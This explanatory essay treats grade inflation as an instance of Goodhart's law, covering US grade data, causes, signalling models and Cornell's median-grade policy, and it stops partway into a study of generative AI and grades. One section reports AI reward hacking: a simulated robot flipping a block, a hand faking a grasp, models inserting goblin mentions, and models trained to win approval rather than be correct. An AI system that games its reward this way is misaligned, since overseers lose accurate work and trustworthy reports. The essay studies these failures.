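# Grade inflation as an example of Goodhart's law in writing about AI

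## Why is grade inflation cited as a case of Goodhart's law, and what do writers on AI take from it?

Grade inflation is a rise in academic grades without a matching rise in what students know or can do. People use the term most often about American high schools and universities, where average grades have climbed for decades. They also cite it as an example of Goodhart's law, usually worded "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Writers on artificial intelligence use it to illustrate the same law, because researchers who train systems to score well on a measure sometimes find that the score has risen but the work has not improved.

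An employer sees an A-minus in introductory statistics on a student's transcript and wants to know whether she can analyse data. The employer has no direct way to find out without hiring her, and so relies on the grade. Her ability is the *true goal*, the thing the employer cares about, and the grade is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for it. The instructor who assigned the grade is the *grader*; in other settings the grader may be an institution or a computer program. If a student with the same grasp of statistics takes the same course twenty years later and gets an A, that is grade inflation, because the grade has risen without any increase in ability. It would not be inflation if the later student knew more, so rising average grades alone cannot show that grades are inflated.

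Grade inflation often comes with *grade compression*, the crowding of grades near the top of the scale. Students who already had an A cannot move up, so the students below catch up with them, and differences that used to show on the transcript disappear. If the scale had no top and every instructor raised every grade by the same half step, an employer who knew about the change could subtract the half step and lose no information. Compression can also happen without inflation, when a whole class masters the material.

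Grades become targets because people act on them. When a grade decides admission, a scholarship or a first job, the student and often the school have a reason to push it up. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly people, or a training process, push up a proxy such as a grade. *It's Time to Stop Using Grades* (2024), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, starts from the fact that instructors use grades both to evaluate students and to motivate them, which works only while grades measure understanding reasonably well.

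### From monetary targets to degree results

Charles Goodhart, a British economist who served as Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, was thinking of central banks when he stated his law. In the early 1970s, several of them adopted monetary targets to control inflation. Each chose the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income and tried to manage it. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in the measures that countries had chosen as targets. At a July 1975 conference in Sydney, whose papers the Reserve Bank of Australia published the following year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. He meant the remark as a humorous throwaway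 line and says he based it on only limited observation.

The popular wording is broader than this. *goodhart as epistemologist*, an essay on the law's history, notes the slip from "statistical regularity" to "measure", and that Goodhart was talking only about British monetary targeting. The slip matters for schools because a regularity is a relation between two things, such as a grade and an ability, and the useful question is what happens to that relation when people try to influence the grade.

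A measure sometimes stays reliable after it becomes a target. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, from Unintended Consequences, quotes at length the economist Noah Smith, who calls Goodhart's original sentence obviously false and offers hand-washing as a counterexample. Governments pushed people to wash their hands, and places with more hand-washing still had less disease, because washing does prevent disease. By the same reasoning, a grade stays as informative as before if a student raises it by studying harder, but not if she raises it by pleading with the instructor. So the law is better read as a warning about ways to raise a score without advancing the goal than as a claim that every target fails.

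Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about evaluating public programmes, arrived at a similar idea in the 1970s. He claimed that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's second claim, about harm to the monitored activity, goes beyond Goodhart's remark, which covers only the indicator.

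Campbell's school example was an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors gave disadvantaged children extra teaching and were paid according to how much each child's test scores rose. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but that they lost this value and distorted the teaching once scores became its purpose. Grades can become less informative without the education getting worse, for example if an instructor marks more generously but teaches exactly as before. If students respond to easy marks by working less, however, both get worse. Computational Complexity takes the more pessimistic view that chasing grades may undermine a student's mastery of the material.

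The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. McIntyre (2000), a short note by a Cambridge mathematician, traces it from Goodhart to Strathern through Keith Hoskin, who wrote about the history of accountability in 1996. Hoskin wrote that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. Strathern tightened this in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the official scrutiny of British universities' teaching, research and administration, which she calls audit.

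Strathern's next sentence is about students' results. The more a 2.1 becomes an expectation, she writes, "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances". A 2.1, or upper second, is the class of British honours degree below a first. The extract in Unintended Consequences omits the "2.1", so its readers would not know that the passage refers to a class of degree. In the same extracts, she traces the story back to a Cambridge proposal of 1792 that examiners mark every answer numerically, which made it possible to rank candidates and then to set targets for them.

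An academic grade has therefore accompanied the familiar form of the law from the start. In her sentence, though, Strathern describes something closer to compression than to inflation, and she does not accuse examiners of lowering their standards. A result that nearly everyone gets cannot separate one candidate from another, even if every student worked harder and earned the 2.1.

### Cheating, teaching to the test and lenient grading

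Writers who use schools to explain Goodhart's law tend to conflate three ways a score can diverge from what a student knows.

A student who cheats deceives the grader, who applies the usual standard to correct answers but is wrong about whose work they are. Teaching to the test involves no such deception, because the students can answer the questions. But the questions only sample a larger subject, and a class that has drilled them may know little of the rest. Lenient grading requires nothing new from the student. The same essay earns a better mark because the grader has relaxed the standard. The grader may know what the essay is worth, but the employer or admissions officer who later reads the transcript is misinformed.

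Copying, drilling and lenient grading can all raise grades without raising knowledge, so they can all contribute to grade inflation as defined above. However, people who complain of grade inflation usually mean lenient grading, and Computational Complexity treats inflation and academic dishonesty as separate reasons why grades have weakened. The remedies also differ, since an invigilator can stop copying and fresh questions can defeat drilling, but neither prevents lenient grading.

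Goodhart's own account can also cover teachers who mark generously. Most retellings mention only that the people being controlled change their behaviour to meet the target. Goodhart adds that authorities who set a target want to show that they met it, and may change their own conduct or not intervene when they notice someone manipulating the result. A university that announces a target for graduation rates and then ignores falling pass marks would fit that description closely.

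### Reward hacking and the four variants

Writers on AI use these examples to explain *reward hacking*, a problem in which an AI system earns a high score in training or testing without doing what the score was meant to reward. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a program tries out behaviours, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those that earned more. Its designers have to choose the reward, but they can seldom write down everything they want.

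*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking the block up and placing it was hard, so the system flipped it over, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward. In another case, people judged from a camera image whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the system learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object so that it looked like a grasp.

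Often the score comes from a *reward model*, a program that developers train to predict human judgements and then use to train another model. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts how OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and the habit spread when OpenAI used some of their outputs to train further models.

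These failures have different causes. In the most widely used classification, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) imagine a "regulator" who has a goal G, cannot observe it, and acts on a metric M instead. The relation between M and G can then collapse in four ways.

*Regressional* Goodhart can occur without misconduct. The metric is the goal plus random error, M = G + noise, so selecting for high M partly selects for lucky errors. Suppose a university admits applicants on exam marks, where knowledge has a standard deviation of 10 points and luck on the day has an independent standard deviation of 5. If both follow bell curves, on average four fifths of an applicant's lead over the average mark reflects knowledge, because 10²/(10² + 5²) = 0.8. Applicants who scored 25 points above average will therefore be about 20 points above average in knowledge. Manheim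 and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. One of their examples is an anemometer that reads too low once the wind is too strong for it. A grading scale with a ceiling behaves similarly. A higher average may be a fair sign of greater knowledge among students with grades between C and B-plus, but among students with nearly straight As, the remaining differences may have more to do with who avoided the hard courses.

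*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Both of Manheim and Garrabrant's school examples are of this kind. In the first, a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills. Those skills are part of why students' scores on two tests usually agree, so after the training one score is likely to be a weaker guide to the other. In the second, which is closest to grade inflation, a teacher simply changes the test scores or grades. This adds nothing to learning, and it makes the scores useless as a measure of it, or less useful if the teacher changes only some of them.

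*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims, and Manheim and Garrabrant include Campbell's law in this category. In the version with incentives, the regulator ties a reward to the metric, so the agent pursues the metric in addition to its original goal. For example, a student who wanted free evenings now also wants a good grade. *What is Goodhart's law?*, an explainer from AISafety.info, gives a similar example in which good grades stand in for ability, so students have a reason to cheat because grades are easier to fake.

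Manheim and Garrabrant explain in a footnote that their example of a teacher who changes grades is a causal case only if the teacher is assumed to be the regulator, the person whose goal is learning. If the teacher is an agent working under someone else's rules, the case is adversarial. An instructor who raises essay grades to be kind and forgets what the grades are for is making the causal mistake, while one who raises them to get good student evaluations is responding to an incentive. Grade inflation probably contains a good deal of both, and nobody could tell them apart from the transcript alone.

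### How writers on AI use schools

Most of the school examples in AI writing concern students who cheat or schools that drill for tests. Krakovna and colleagues open with a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers instead of learning the material, and treat this as a loophole in the task. The AISafety.info explainer gives the example of the cheating student and also of school districts whose funding depends on test scores, so that teachers teach to the test. It then extends the point to language models, where a developer who trains a model on a supervisor's approval may get answers that the supervisor believes are good, whether or not they are.

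Some machine-learning researchers defend a stronger version of the law, based on overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training objective while its performance on new data stalls and then deteriorates. The stronger law says that if people optimise a proxy effectively enough, the goal ends up worse off than if they had not optimised the proxy at all. They argue that standardised testing follows the same pattern, with schools improving at first and then narrowing their teaching to the kinds of question on the test. Training on slightly randomised data reduces overfitting, and similarly, setting quizzes at unannounced times gives students less reason to cram. The stronger law restates Campbell's second claim in machine-learning terms, and its school example is again teaching to the test.

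Writers on AI less often cite grade inflation in its ordinary sense of lenient grading. The Goodhart's law entry on LessWrong, a forum central to discussion of AI alignment, uses the example of a Soviet factory that met its quota by making large numbers of tiny shoes. The entry on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, uses a hypothetical university that promotes researchers by counting their papers. Lenient grading comes up mostly in the comments. One LessWrong commenter argues that grades go wrong because they serve three purposes at once: feedback to the student, a teacher's recommendation to employers and universities, and comparison between students everywhere. In the commenter's view, administrators care mainly about comparison and so favour policies that raise the school's average, while teachers mostly want grades for feedback and recommendation. Another commenter,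 discussing an experiment with small language models, asked whether two models that graded and learned from each other would gradually inflate each other's grades. In that case the grader is at fault, whereas in the homework-copying example the student is. How useful the comparison is depends largely on which of the two reward hacking more closely resembles.

The fullest treatment, Duffy's *Mesa-Optimization is Destroying Education* (2026), instead applies a term from AI alignment to schools. A 2019 paper on learned optimisation introduced "mesa-optimization" to describe what happens when a training process, searching for a model that scores well, finds one that itself pursues an internal objective, which may differ from the one the designers set. Duffy, a data scientist, argues that the base objective of schools and universities is learning, but that they have also come to pursue success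 rates, student satisfaction and admissions to good colleges. At each stage, someone softens the feedback to a student for fear of harming the student's prospects, and the softer grade gives the next institution less information about the student.

The borrowed term "mesa-optimizer" adds little here. It originally meant a trained model that runs its own internal search, whereas a department that eases its marking to keep enrolments up consists of people responding to incentives they understand. Campbell's law already covers that, and Duffy relies on it throughout. Duffy's account of how inflated grades affect the next institution is more useful. A university has to place students in mathematics courses after high schools have graded them generously, and employers turn to internships and portfolios because the university grades generously too. Duffy wants AI systems to take over assessment,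 arguing that anyone could inspect a program's published difficulty settings, while a teacher inflates grades in private. But Duffy concedes that judging such schools by a single national test could bring back the problem Campbell's law describes.

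## How far have grades risen, and what information has been lost?

Nobody in the United States systematically collects data on college grades, as the blog Conversable Economist (2016) points out. Most of what people know about the trend comes from two professors who gathered the records themselves, Stuart Rojstaczer, formerly of Duke University, and Christopher Healy of Furman University.

### Eighty years of college grades

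In *Grading in American Colleges and Universities* (2010), Rojstaczer and Healy combined recent grades from more than 160 colleges, with a total enrollment of over two million students, with older records from more than 80. Each of the older series covers at least 15 years, and the earliest go back to the 1930s. Rojstaczer and Healy relied on administrators, archivists and other professors for help with the records.

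Average grades rose measurably in the 1930s and 1940s and rapidly in the 1960s, then stayed level or fell for about a decade. They began rising again in the 1980s, by roughly 0.1 points per decade on a scale where an A counts as 4 and a B as 3. In a second paper, the two professors looked at letter grades from more than 200 four-year colleges. By the late 2000s, about 43% of all grades were A's, 28 percentage points more than in 1960, according to the University of Washington's web page *Grade Inflation*, which summarises the paper. This implies that about 15% of grades were A's in 1960. The share of B's hardly changed, so the additional A's replaced C's, D's and F's.

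Their 2016 update found that the trend had continued, with the average GPA at four-year colleges rising from about 2.85 in 1983 to 3.15 in 2013. *Grade inflation continues in US colleges* (Jaschik, 2016) reports that the share of A's at these colleges was growing by five or six percentage points a decade, while the shares of B's and C's were now shrinking. At community colleges, A's were still the most common grade, at more than 36%, but their share had fallen slightly in recent years.

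The sample is large but not random, since it includes only colleges whose grades Rojstaczer and Healy could get. Rojstaczer says that most institutions hide their grades out of embarrassment. If the most generous colleges are also the most secretive, the true average is higher than the published one. The trend is probably more reliable than the level, because the older records follow the same colleges for many years. The size of the 2016 sample is also a little unclear. Conversable Economist reports over 400 colleges with more than four million students, while Jaschik puts the enrolment behind the findings at about one million. The figures may differ because only some of the colleges had records long enough to show a trend, as in 2010.

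*Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025), a report by Harvard's dean of undergraduate education, gives the share of A's as 24% of all grades in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. That is a rise of about 18 percentage points a decade, three times the national rate in the 2016 update. Harvard is therefore a poor guide to the average college, but it shows what happens when most grades are already at the top of the scale.

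### Did students simply get better?

Lee, Kuncel and Sackett (2026) stress in *Graduate grade inflation at a U.S. research-intensive university* that researchers have to rule out real improvement before calling the rise in grades inflation. Students may have arrived better prepared or learned more once enrolled. Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022) test these explanations most thoroughly in *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?*, using three sets of data.

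Two national surveys followed the high school classes of 1992 and 2004. The average first-year college GPA rose from 2.44 to 2.65 between the two classes, while the average college entrant fell from the 59th percentile of maths scores to the 56th. A larger share of high school graduates was going to college, so entrants were less prepared on average. Among students with similar backgrounds and test scores, grades rose by about 0.3 points, compared with 0.21 overall.

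They then studied nine large public universities, where first-year averages rose by 0.019 points a year among students who entered between 1990 and 2000. Among students with the same admissions test scores, home postcode, university, major and first-semester courses, averages still rose by 0.014 points a year. Changes in preparation and course choice together could therefore explain only about a quarter of the rise.

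Neither comparison rules out that students learned more after they arrived. To test this, the economists used final exams that a public liberal arts college had repeated across years. In each of two compulsory science courses, nine of the twelve final exams given between 2001 and 2012 were identical to an exam from another year, and machines or teams of instructors marked them. Among students with the same score on the same exam, course grades rose by 0.06 points a year, which would come to more than half a letter grade over a decade.

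This is very direct evidence of lenient grading, although it comes from two courses at one college. The final exam counted for only 20 to 26% of the course grade, so students could in principle have improved at everything else, but that improvement would have to be large without showing up in the exam results.

Denning and colleagues also found that higher grades may have inflated a second measure, the graduation rate. Between the two national surveys, the share of college entrants who graduated rose by 3.77 percentage points, and higher first-year grades accounted statistically for 95% of the increase. Many colleges dismiss students whose average falls below about 2.0, so more generous grades keep more students enrolled. The economists caution against reading the 95% as a causal estimate. Still, the higher graduation rate is probably not proof that colleges were teaching better.

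There is less evidence about graduate schools. Lee and colleagues studied 22 years of records from about 40,000 master's and doctoral students at one university. After allowing for students' scores on the graduate admissions test, they found what they call preliminary evidence of grade inflation, with large differences between programmes.

No one has published a test of Harvard's grades like the one based on the science exams. Claybaugh infers inflation from the fact that Harvard defines an A as work of "exceptional quality" but 60.2% of all its grades were As. Nearly all the faculty members she surveyed also thought that grades did not match the quality of the work. But students reported spending 6.30 hours a week outside class on each course in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015, so some of the rise in grades may reflect extra effort. Harvard's figures are therefore conclusive evidence of grade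 compression but only suggestive evidence of inflation.

### Do grades still predict anything?

The sociologists Evangeleen Pattison, Eric Grodsky and Chandra Muller argued in 2013 that average grades don't show whether grades have lost value as a signal. If grades had lost that value, the sociologists reasoned, high grades would no longer go with better jobs and higher pay. According to Inside Higher Ed, they tested this with federal surveys that followed students for years and took grades from transcripts rather than students' memories. Graduates with higher grades remained more likely to enter prestigious professions. The link between grades and pay weakened slightly over the decades, but the change was not statistically significant.

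The sociologists also reported that average grades at four-year colleges had fallen from 2.73 in 1972 to 2.50 in 1982 and 2.33 in 1992. Rojstaczer replied that there must be a "huge error" in the data, although he did not know where. The sociologists rechecked their numbers and stood by them. Pattison explained that an average depends heavily on which students a researcher counts. One earlier study, for example, had included only students who completed ten credits, which would leave out many who did badly and dropped out early.

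The sociologists' figures stop in 1992, so the dispute over averages matters less than it seems to. According to Rojstaczer and Healy, grades had been level or falling for much of the two decades before that, and most of the later rise came afterward. The cutoff also means that the finding about jobs and pay can't establish whether grades kept their value as A's rose from about 31% of grades in 1988 to 43% twenty years later. The finding does show that grades were still informative when people were already complaining about inflation. Inside Higher Ed notes that a Harvard committee had made the same complaint in 1894.

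The sociologists went further and concluded that there was "virtually no support" for grade inflation across higher education. This does not follow from the link between grades and students' jobs and pay. If every instructor raised every grade by the same amount, the students with the best grades would still get the best jobs, even though grades had risen without any increase in knowledge.

The pay difference associated with a grade point is also hard to interpret. In a footnote to their 2022 paper, Denning and colleagues explain that if all grades rise together and the highest reach the top of the scale, each remaining point represents a larger difference in performance, so the pay difference per point should rise. If some instructors inflate more than others, grades become less reliable and the pay difference should fall. The two effects could cancel out, and a researcher who saw no change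 might wrongly conclude that grading had stayed the same.

### What can an employer learn from an A?

A correlation with pay averages over students of every level, but people who read transcripts usually have a narrower question, such as whether a student is in the top tenth. Suppose that grades in a course follow ability exactly. If 24% of students get A's, as at Harvard in 2005, everyone in the top tenth has one, and 10/24, or 42%, of the students with A's are in the top tenth. If 60% get A's, the figure falls to 10/60, or 17%. An employer who wants someone from the top tenth and picks at random among the students with A's will then usually get someone outside it, even though the graders made no mistakes.

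Yet the split between students with an A and students without one carries more information than it did before. The usual unit is the bit, which is the amount someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a share *p* of the students gets A's, then learning whether a particular student got one is worth

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

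bits. This comes to 0.80 bits when *p* is 0.24 and 0.97 bits when *p* is 0.60, because 60 to 40 is closer to an even split.

The rise in A's helps people who want to identify weaker students. Suppose a tutoring centre is looking for the bottom 40% of the class. When 24% got A's, a student without one had a 53% chance of being in that group (40/76). When 60% get A's, every student without one is in it. But whether a student got an A now gives less information about whether they are in the top tenth, down from 0.23 bits to 0.08.

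A real transcript also has grades below A, which change the total information. If the students without A's were spread evenly over four lower grades, the whole scale would carry 2.3 bits when 24% got A's and 1.8 bits when 60% did, because the lower grades would separate fewer students. Even the split between A and not-A carries less information as the share of A's rises past half, and would fall to 0.72 bits at 80%. So Harvard's grades have lost information in most senses that matter to a prize committee, but not for someone who only wants to know who is struggling.

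### Shifts, ceilings and uneven leniency

In the example, we assumed that every grader applies the same standard. The damage from inflation depends heavily on whether that is true. A uniform shift in grades does the least damage, because an employer who knows its size can subtract it.

Subtracting the average rise from grades cannot distinguish between students who have all reached the maximum. At Harvard a student needed an average of 3.989 in 2025 to graduate *summa cum laude*, the highest honour. An A-minus is worth 3.7, so over 32 courses a student with one A-minus and otherwise straight A's averages 3.991, while a student with two averages 3.981. A single A-minus can therefore decide who receives the honour, and that grade may have more to do with one strict instructor than with the student. In *On the urgency of reining in A’s*, a Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences interview with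 members of the university's grading committee, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber describes the result as less signal and more noise. Dozens of students now share the prize for the highest average, where a tie between two was once news. According to Claybaugh, some prize committees have begun to rely on confidential letters to find out which students with A's stood out.

Grade ceilings also mislead researchers. When nearly everyone has the same grade, nothing can correlate strongly with grades. Lee and colleagues point out that an admissions test may then look like a poor predictor of academic success only because grades no longer vary enough.

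Uneven leniency can also put students in the wrong order. Rojstaczer and Healy found that science departments graded about 0.4 points lower than humanities departments, and that private colleges graded 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than public ones with equally talented students. A chemistry student with a 3.3 looks weaker than a literature student with a 3.5, but is probably stronger if the two departments' students are equally able. An employer can correct for this only by knowing the standards of each college and department. Education Next's *The Gentleman's A* reports that, in its data, tough and lenient teachers often work in the same school, so even that knowledge is sometimes not enough.

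Most of this unevenness is old. The gap between the sciences and the humanities goes back at least 40 years in Rojstaczer and Healy's data, and sparse records suggest it existed in the 1930s. The gap between private and public colleges opened in the 1950s and has been stable since the 1980s. The recent rise in grades has therefore added a ceiling to a scale that was already uneven. The ceiling is harder to correct afterwards than the unevenness, because no adjustment can separate two students who both have straight A's.

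### Does lenient grading harm learning?

If Campbell was right that pressure on an indicator also harms the activity it is meant to measure, students should be learning less as well as getting less informative grades. In theory, easier grading could reduce or increase learning, because an easy A gives a good student less reason to study, but an easy pass may keep a struggling student from giving up.

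In *Easy A's, Less Pay*, Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) tested this in high schools. They used records of about 868,000 Los Angeles students from 2004 to 2013, and Maryland records from 2013 to 2023 that linked students to later college enrolment and earnings. They estimated how much higher each maths and English teacher's grades were than the students' test scores, earlier grades and other characteristics would predict. They separately estimated how readily each teacher gave a passing grade instead of an F.

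Teachers who inflated average grades harmed their students. In Los Angeles, students whose teachers were one standard deviation more lenient than average scored about 0.02 standard deviations lower in maths and English the following year. That effect is small, but it is a fifth as large in maths, and over a third as large in English, as the effect of having a teacher one standard deviation better at raising test scores. These students were also less likely to finish high school, by 0.8 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.1 in Maryland. In Maryland, they were less likely to enrol in college and earned $56 to $145 less a year in the first six years after they were due to leave school.

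Students whose teachers gave unexpectedly high grades did worse afterwards, which suggests that the teachers were lenient. If the teachers had instead been good at teaching things the tests miss, such as working in groups, their students should have done better.

The study's best-known figure, a loss of $213,872 in lifetime earnings, is the combined loss of the roughly 92 students whom one such teacher has in one year, or about $2,300 each. The economists took the average loss in early earnings, about 0.9%, and applied it to $522,000, an estimate from outside the study of what a lifetime's earnings are worth today. They then multiplied by the number of students and divided by two, because they had measured the joint leniency of a maths teacher and an English teacher. The calculation assumes that a percentage loss seen in the first six years lasts for a whole career, which nobody can yet check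 for these students.

Lenient passing, by contrast, left later test scores unchanged, made students less likely to repeat a year, and raised high school graduation by 0.5 percentage points in Los Angeles (a marginally significant result) and 0.2 points in Maryland. The benefits went mainly to students with weak grades before high school. But students whose teachers passed leniently were later less likely to enter and complete four-year degrees and more likely to enrol in two-year ones. They may have earned slightly more at first, but any gain faded within a few years.

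The study supports half of Campbell's claim. It is good evidence that generous average grades reduce learning, but it does not show whether those teachers were generous because grades are used in admissions and hiring. As the economists acknowledge, it also compares teachers who worked at the same time, not strict decades with lenient decades. A student with one easy teacher can spend the spare hours on a harder course. If every teacher became easier at once, the effect could be larger or smaller.

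Harvard's students seem to have made something like that trade. Claybaugh found that once they are sure of an A, they put their energy into additional courses or demanding extracurricular activities. They also avoid courses they expect to find more valuable if those courses might spoil a perfect record. They report working more hours per course than students did in 2015, so the damage at Harvard may be more to their choice of courses than to the amount they study.

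## Who or what pushes grades up, and can it be stopped?

For Harvard's October 2025 report, Claybaugh asked faculty members whether they could give students the grades they had earned. About half said they could not, and the rest said they could only with difficulty. She surveyed people who direct undergraduate programmes or teach large introductory courses, so the figure may not hold for the whole faculty. But these are experienced graders, and they described several pressures.

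### Ratings, enrolments and complaints

Instructors may give high grades in the hope of getting good student ratings, which help with reappointment and tenure. Harvard once let faculty opt out of evaluation but made participation compulsory in 2008. Claybaugh reports that teaching fellows and untenured faculty now fear that low scores will harm their careers.

The evidence that lenient grading earns professors better ratings is mixed. The Manhattan Institute's *A for Average*, a think-tank report, quotes two University of Washington researchers, Anthony Greenwald and Gerald Gillmore, who concluded in 1997 that a professor can get higher ratings by giving higher grades, other things being equal. That last condition matters because students who learn a lot should both earn high grades and like the course. Harvard's analysis found that grades predicted ratings only weakly and that workload did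 not predict them at all. Grade compression may partly explain the weak link with grades. But faculty members believe that grades and workload determine their ratings, and that belief is enough to make them grade generously, even if doing so doesn't improve their ratings.

Departments gain from lenient grading if it attracts students. At Harvard, high enrolments guarantee teaching work for graduate students and can help a department get new faculty positions. Students can gain by complaining. *Grade Inflation under the Threat of Students' Nuisance* (Franz, 2007) models this as a game in which the threat of pestering alone can lead a professor to raise grades. Students in the model are more likely to pester than study when the professor is lenient, studying is hard, or pestering is easy and brings a large benefit.

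Some causes in Claybaugh's report involve no such bargain. For about a decade, Harvard College urged instructors to remember that some students arrive less prepared or face difficulties at home. Many instructors were unsure how to help and became more lenient, especially during the year of remote teaching. Others gave an A to everyone who completed the work, or replaced high-stakes exams with frequent small assignments, which turned out to reward effort more than mastery.

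The timing helps separate these explanations, though only roughly. Harvard's grades rose slowly in the early 2010s, faster in the late 2010s, and then jumped during remote teaching before levelling off. The change to student ratings came in 2008, long before the faster rise, so it is unlikely to be the main cause, and the appeals for leniency fit the dates better.

### Why a college might inflate its own grades

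A college knows more about its students than employers do, which gives it a reason to inflate grades. *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, working paper 2005, journal version 2007) shows how this can happen even when employers understand the college's motives.

In their model, a school has good students and mediocre students. The share of good students is φ_F in a strong year and φ_U in a weak one. The school knows which kind of year it is, but employers know only the probability of a strong year, π, and how many A's the school gave. The school can give A's to a share φ_F or φ_U of its students, and it inflates grades when it chooses φ_F in a weak year. It wants all its graduates to earn high salaries, but it gives a good student's pay *R* times as much weight as a mediocre student's (*R* > 1), because outstanding alumni bring it more prestige and donations.

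Suppose a good graduate is worth $80,000 a year to an employer and a mediocre one $40,000. Out of 100 students, 60 are good in a strong year and 30 in a weak one. One year in three is strong. If employers took every A at face value, the school could give 30 mediocre students an A in each weak year and double their pay without hurting anyone else at the school. Employers anticipate this, so when they see 60 A's, they offer each A student less than $80,000. The lower offer hurts the good students, which gives the school a reason to limit the extra A's.

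The two forces balance when the school inflates in half of its weak years. Half of the years with 60 A's are then truly strong, three quarters of the A students in those years are good, and employers pay $70,000 for an A. In a weak year, inflation gains 30 mediocre students $30,000 each, or $900,000 in total. It costs 30 good students $10,000 each, which the school counts three times, so the loss also comes to $900,000. If the school inflated less often, employers would pay more for an A and inflation would become worthwhile again. In general, the probability of inflating in a weak year is

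*p* = [π/(1 − π)] × (φ_F/φ_U) × [1/(*R* − 1)],

up to a maximum of 1.

The school would do better if it could commit itself to honest grading. Its good students earn $10,000 less in strong years, and inflation brings it no net gain in weak ones. But employers have no reason to trust a promise to grade honestly, because the school is tempted to break it in a weak year. Chan and colleagues compare this to a well-known result about monetary policy, that a central bank does better by binding itself to a rule than by deciding case by case.

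Chan and colleagues' model produces grade inflation with only one school, although people often describe it as a race between colleges to place their graduates. They deliberately leave out competition for a fixed number of jobs. When they add a second school that tends to have strong years at the same time as the first, inflation spreads because many A's at one school make many A's at the other more believable to employers. In Yang and Yip's *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation* (2003), it spreads instead because each university ignores how its own generous grading lowers the average quality of students with good grades.

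These theories explain why grades might exaggerate ability at a given moment, but they do not by themselves explain why grades have risen for decades. Chan and colleagues suggest that colleges may have come to care more about placing all their students, relative to the consequences of being caught exaggerating. The harm to employers is also disputed. An article on VoxEU, an economics site, argues that the freedom to inflate grades can encourage schools to invest in better teaching, and that employers may gain more from the better teaching than they lose from less informative grades.

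### What happened when Cornell published its median grades

The average grade can rise without any instructor becoming more lenient. Suppose 100 students take a course with an average of 3.7 and another 100 take one with an average of 3.3, so the overall average is 3.5. If 50 students switch to the easier course and each course keeps its average, the overall average rises to 3.6.

Cornell University may have caused such a shift by accident. In 1996 its faculty senate voted to publish the median grade in every course, both online and on transcripts. The senate hoped students would take harder courses if transcript readers could see that a B-minus in one course might be a better performance than a B-plus in another. The medians went online in autumn 1997, but technical problems delayed the change to transcripts. So for years students could look up which courses were easy, but employers could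 not see this on transcripts.

*Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades* (Bar and Zussman, 2005) examined more than 800,000 enrolments in Cornell's College of Arts and Sciences from 1990 to 2004. Enrolment in a course did not depend on its past median grade until the medians went online, after which courses with higher medians attracted more students. Visits to the website peaked around course registration, and the most talented students were less drawn to lenient courses, as one would expect of students who can get a high grade anywhere. A before-and-after comparison at one university can't exclude other causes, and Bar and Zussman write only that the change in behaviour may have contributed to grade inflation. But there is good evidence that students used the medians to find easier courses.

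The Cornell Daily Sun's *Study Finds Median Grade Reports Lead to Inflation* (2007) reported that median grades would appear on transcripts for students entering in 2008. In principle, this should have made an easy A less valuable. But according to Claybaugh, only the most dedicated students responded by taking harder courses, both at Cornell and at Dartmouth, which adopted a similar policy. The blog NeuroDojo (2024) noted that Cornell dropped the practice after about fifteen years.

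Giving instructors the figures can also backfire. *Information and Inflation* examines a policy at Occidental College of telling instructors the average grades across campus each semester. Grades then rose by 0.08 points more in courses that had been below the average than in courses that had been above it. The tougher graders may have thought they were being unfair, or may not have wanted to stand out.

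### The Vietnam draft

Bar and Zussman describe an apparent consensus that grade inflation began in the 1960s, when instructors hesitated to give male students low grades that could expose them to the Vietnam draft. The rapid rise of the 1960s and the pause that followed partly fit this account, since the United States ended the draft in 1973. But the Vietnam draft cannot explain the rise in the 1930s and 1940s, or directly explain the one that began in the 1980s.

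Even in the 1960s, the draft's effect is also hard to isolate from average grades, because universities changed in many other ways that decade. A better test would compare men's grades with women's, since women did not face the draft. If instructors were protecting men, men's grades should have risen more, unless instructors felt they had to treat everyone alike. Without such a comparison, the draft remains a plausible cause of part of the rise.

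### Generative AI changes the work that students submit

Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, can raise grades even if instructors keep the same standards and students take the same courses. Students submit better work and earn better grades, but they may have learned nothing more. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* describes a case at Brown University, where the economics professor Roberto Serrano gave his class a take-home exam. The average on the exam had historically been between 65 and 80%. This time it was 96%, and when he tested the students in person, the average fell to 48%.

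One class cannot show how common this is. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) studied 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. He measured each course's exposure to AI as the share of required tasks that involved writing or coding, using syllabuses from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He then compared how grades changed after the release in more and less exposed courses.

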